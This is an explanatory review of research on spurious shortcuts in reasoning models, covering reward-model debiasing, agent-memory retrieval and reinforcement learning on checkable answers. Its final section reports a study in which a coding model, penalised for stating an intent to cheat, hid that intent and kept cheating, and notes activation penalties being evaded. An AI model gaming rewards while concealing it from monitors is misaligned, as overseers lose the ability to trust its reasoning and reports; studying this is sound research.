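Step-level rewards could discourage early shortcuts, as Chen and colleagues argued, if the reward model doesn't follow the same shortcuts. But reward models sometimes give high scores to wrong steps. In one published example, a reward model gave 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

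Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to remove such biases from the scores. They train sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations and collect wrong steps that received high scores. They then select the features whose activity differs most between these steps and all the others. To score a new step, the method sets the suspect features to a range of values, records the reward for each, and averages the results:

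adjusted score = Σ P(Z = z) × score(step, Z = z)

Z is the strength of the suspect features, and P(Z = z) is how often each value occurs in the data.

As an invented example, suppose the reward model gives "Bob has 12 + 5 = 17 pens" a score of 0.9 because the plus sign matches the word "more". Without the feature that responds to this match, the score would be 0.3. If the feature is active in 20% of all steps, the adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A correct subtraction that scores 0.7 with or without the feature would now score higher than the addition.

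Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to choose among candidate steps while a model solved a problem. Across three models and two reward models, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The scores of wrong steps that had been rated too highly fell by about 0.04 on average, so the method corrects only a small part of the bias. Changing random features had almost no effect on the scores.

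To use the method, someone must collect labelled examples of wrong steps with high scores for each reward model. The selected features may also reflect something other than style. If a reward model is bad at judging geometry, a feature for geometry would be more active in its mistakes, and averaging over that feature would discard relevant information. The researchers adjusted only how steps were selected and did not change either model. It remains to be tested whether a model trained on the adjusted scores would take fewer shortcuts in its first steps.

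### Shortcuts in an agent's memory

An agent that stores notes from earlier tasks can carry a shortcut from one run to the next. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that does household chores. When it has to heat something, it retrieves old notes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The agent may then learn to go there whenever a retrieved note mentions one. In the experiments, a single misleading note made later decisions less accurate too, though the agent sometimes partly recovered.

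The proposed remedy, CAMEL, works on the numerical vectors that represent the notes. When the agent stores a note, CAMEL subtracts the average of the notes from the same step, in order to remove whatever they share because of the situation. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL applies a stability test. It looks for directions in which notes vary more between steps than within them, and it assumes that these directions reflect the situation and not the content. It then ranks the retrieved notes by

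σ(m) = median of |⟨v, m⟩|

where m is a note's vector and the median runs over the suspect directions v. Notes with a low σ come first, because their relevance would change little if the query moved in those directions.

CAMEL requires the boundaries between steps but no labels for spurious features. It assumes that the shared situation is irrelevant, which is doubtful when that situation includes where the agent is and what it is holding. The test also doesn't use the query once the notes have been retrieved, since σ depends only on the note. The ranking changes the order of the notes but not which ones are selected, so the agent can still read a misleading one.

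The reported gains are hard to accept as they stand. The main results cover four memory systems, two of them graph-based, each tested on four benchmarks and three types of spurious correlation. In 22 of the 24 comparisons for the graph-based systems, the share of spurious reasoning fell by exactly 19.0, 19.3 or 18.4 percentage points, depending only on the type of correlation. Separate experiments with starting rates from about 34% to 82% would almost never produce such uniform differences. Until someone explains or reproduces these figures, the paper is better evidence that the problem may exist than that the proposed solution works.

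### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Many developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct. In theory, these rewards could encourage shortcuts or teach the model to recover. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect on two kinds of spurious dependence.

One test added a hint such as "I think the answer is w" to the problem, where w was a wrong answer, and kept the model's written reasoning the same. If accuracy fell, the hint had influenced the answer directly. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math problems.

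| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, competition problems | 13.1% | 0% |
| ProofWriter, logic | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| FOLIO, logic | 3.8% | 0% |
| LogiQA, logic | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Multiplication | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Addition | 7.2% | 20.4% |

The hint lost most of its influence on the math and logic problems, even though the training included no logic problems. On plain arithmetic, its influence grew, and the average fell only from 7.5% to 5.5%.

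Fu and colleagues also count the tasks with an ideal causal structure, in which the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the hint. The number rose from one to four out of six. This count somewhat exaggerates the change because it treats an influence as absent when it isn't statistically significant. Before training, the hint's influence of 3.8% on FOLIO counted as absent, while its smaller influence of 3.1% on LogiQA counted as present, probably because the LogiQA test was about three times as large.

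In another test, GPT-4.1 mini added irrelevant numbers to the MATH500 problems. The relative loss of accuracy from these additions shrank from 39% to about 17% during training. This result is more useful than the hint test for understanding shortcuts in a chain of thought, because the model being trained wrote new reasoning for each altered problem. In the hint test, the reasoning was fixed, so the hint could have an effect only at the end.

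Distillation gave a different result. With the same training problems, a distilled model was more accurate on the original problems than one trained by reinforcement learning, but less accurate on problems with irrelevant numbers. Reinforcement learning after distillation narrowed the gap.

The evidence that the two improvements go together is weaker. As the models' causal structures became more ideal during training, the models tended to lose less accuracy to irrelevant numbers (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065). The calculation apparently used eight versions of the models, including two starting points for which both changes are zero by definition.

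On balance, reinforcement learning on checkable answers seems to reduce these small models' reliance on spurious cues, except in arithmetic. The argument that outcome rewards favour shortcuts could still hold, because it concerns cues that predict the reward during training, and wrong hints and irrelevant numbers presumably didn't predict it. The study doesn't show whether the improvement came from the early steps or the later ones.

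### When a penalty hides the shortcut

A training penalty can remove the signs of a shortcut without removing the shortcut itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. The researchers therefore recommend against applying such pressure to a model's written reasoning.

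Cheating on a task differs from relying on a spurious feature, but the warning still applies to early-step regularisation if the penalty depends on the text of the reasoning. A model that loses reward for writing "more means add" could stop writing the phrase but still add whenever it sees the word "more".

Penalising activations may not avoid the problem. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tested a version of their method that used labelled examples to choose the blocked direction. After one pass through the insecure-code data, 0.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were malicious. After two passes, the figure was 3.3%, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute the increase to the model encoding the same behaviour in other directions.

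A causal constraint is harder to evade in this way because it compares the model's behaviour with and without the cue. If the constraint covers every step, including the answer, hiding the cue's influence doesn't help if the cue still changes the output. But the constraint covers only the changes that developers included in their pairs of problems. Tests of either defence should therefore use cues that were absent from training and check whether they still change the answer, since a lower reading on the penalised feature could mean only that the model now represents the shortcut elsewhere.
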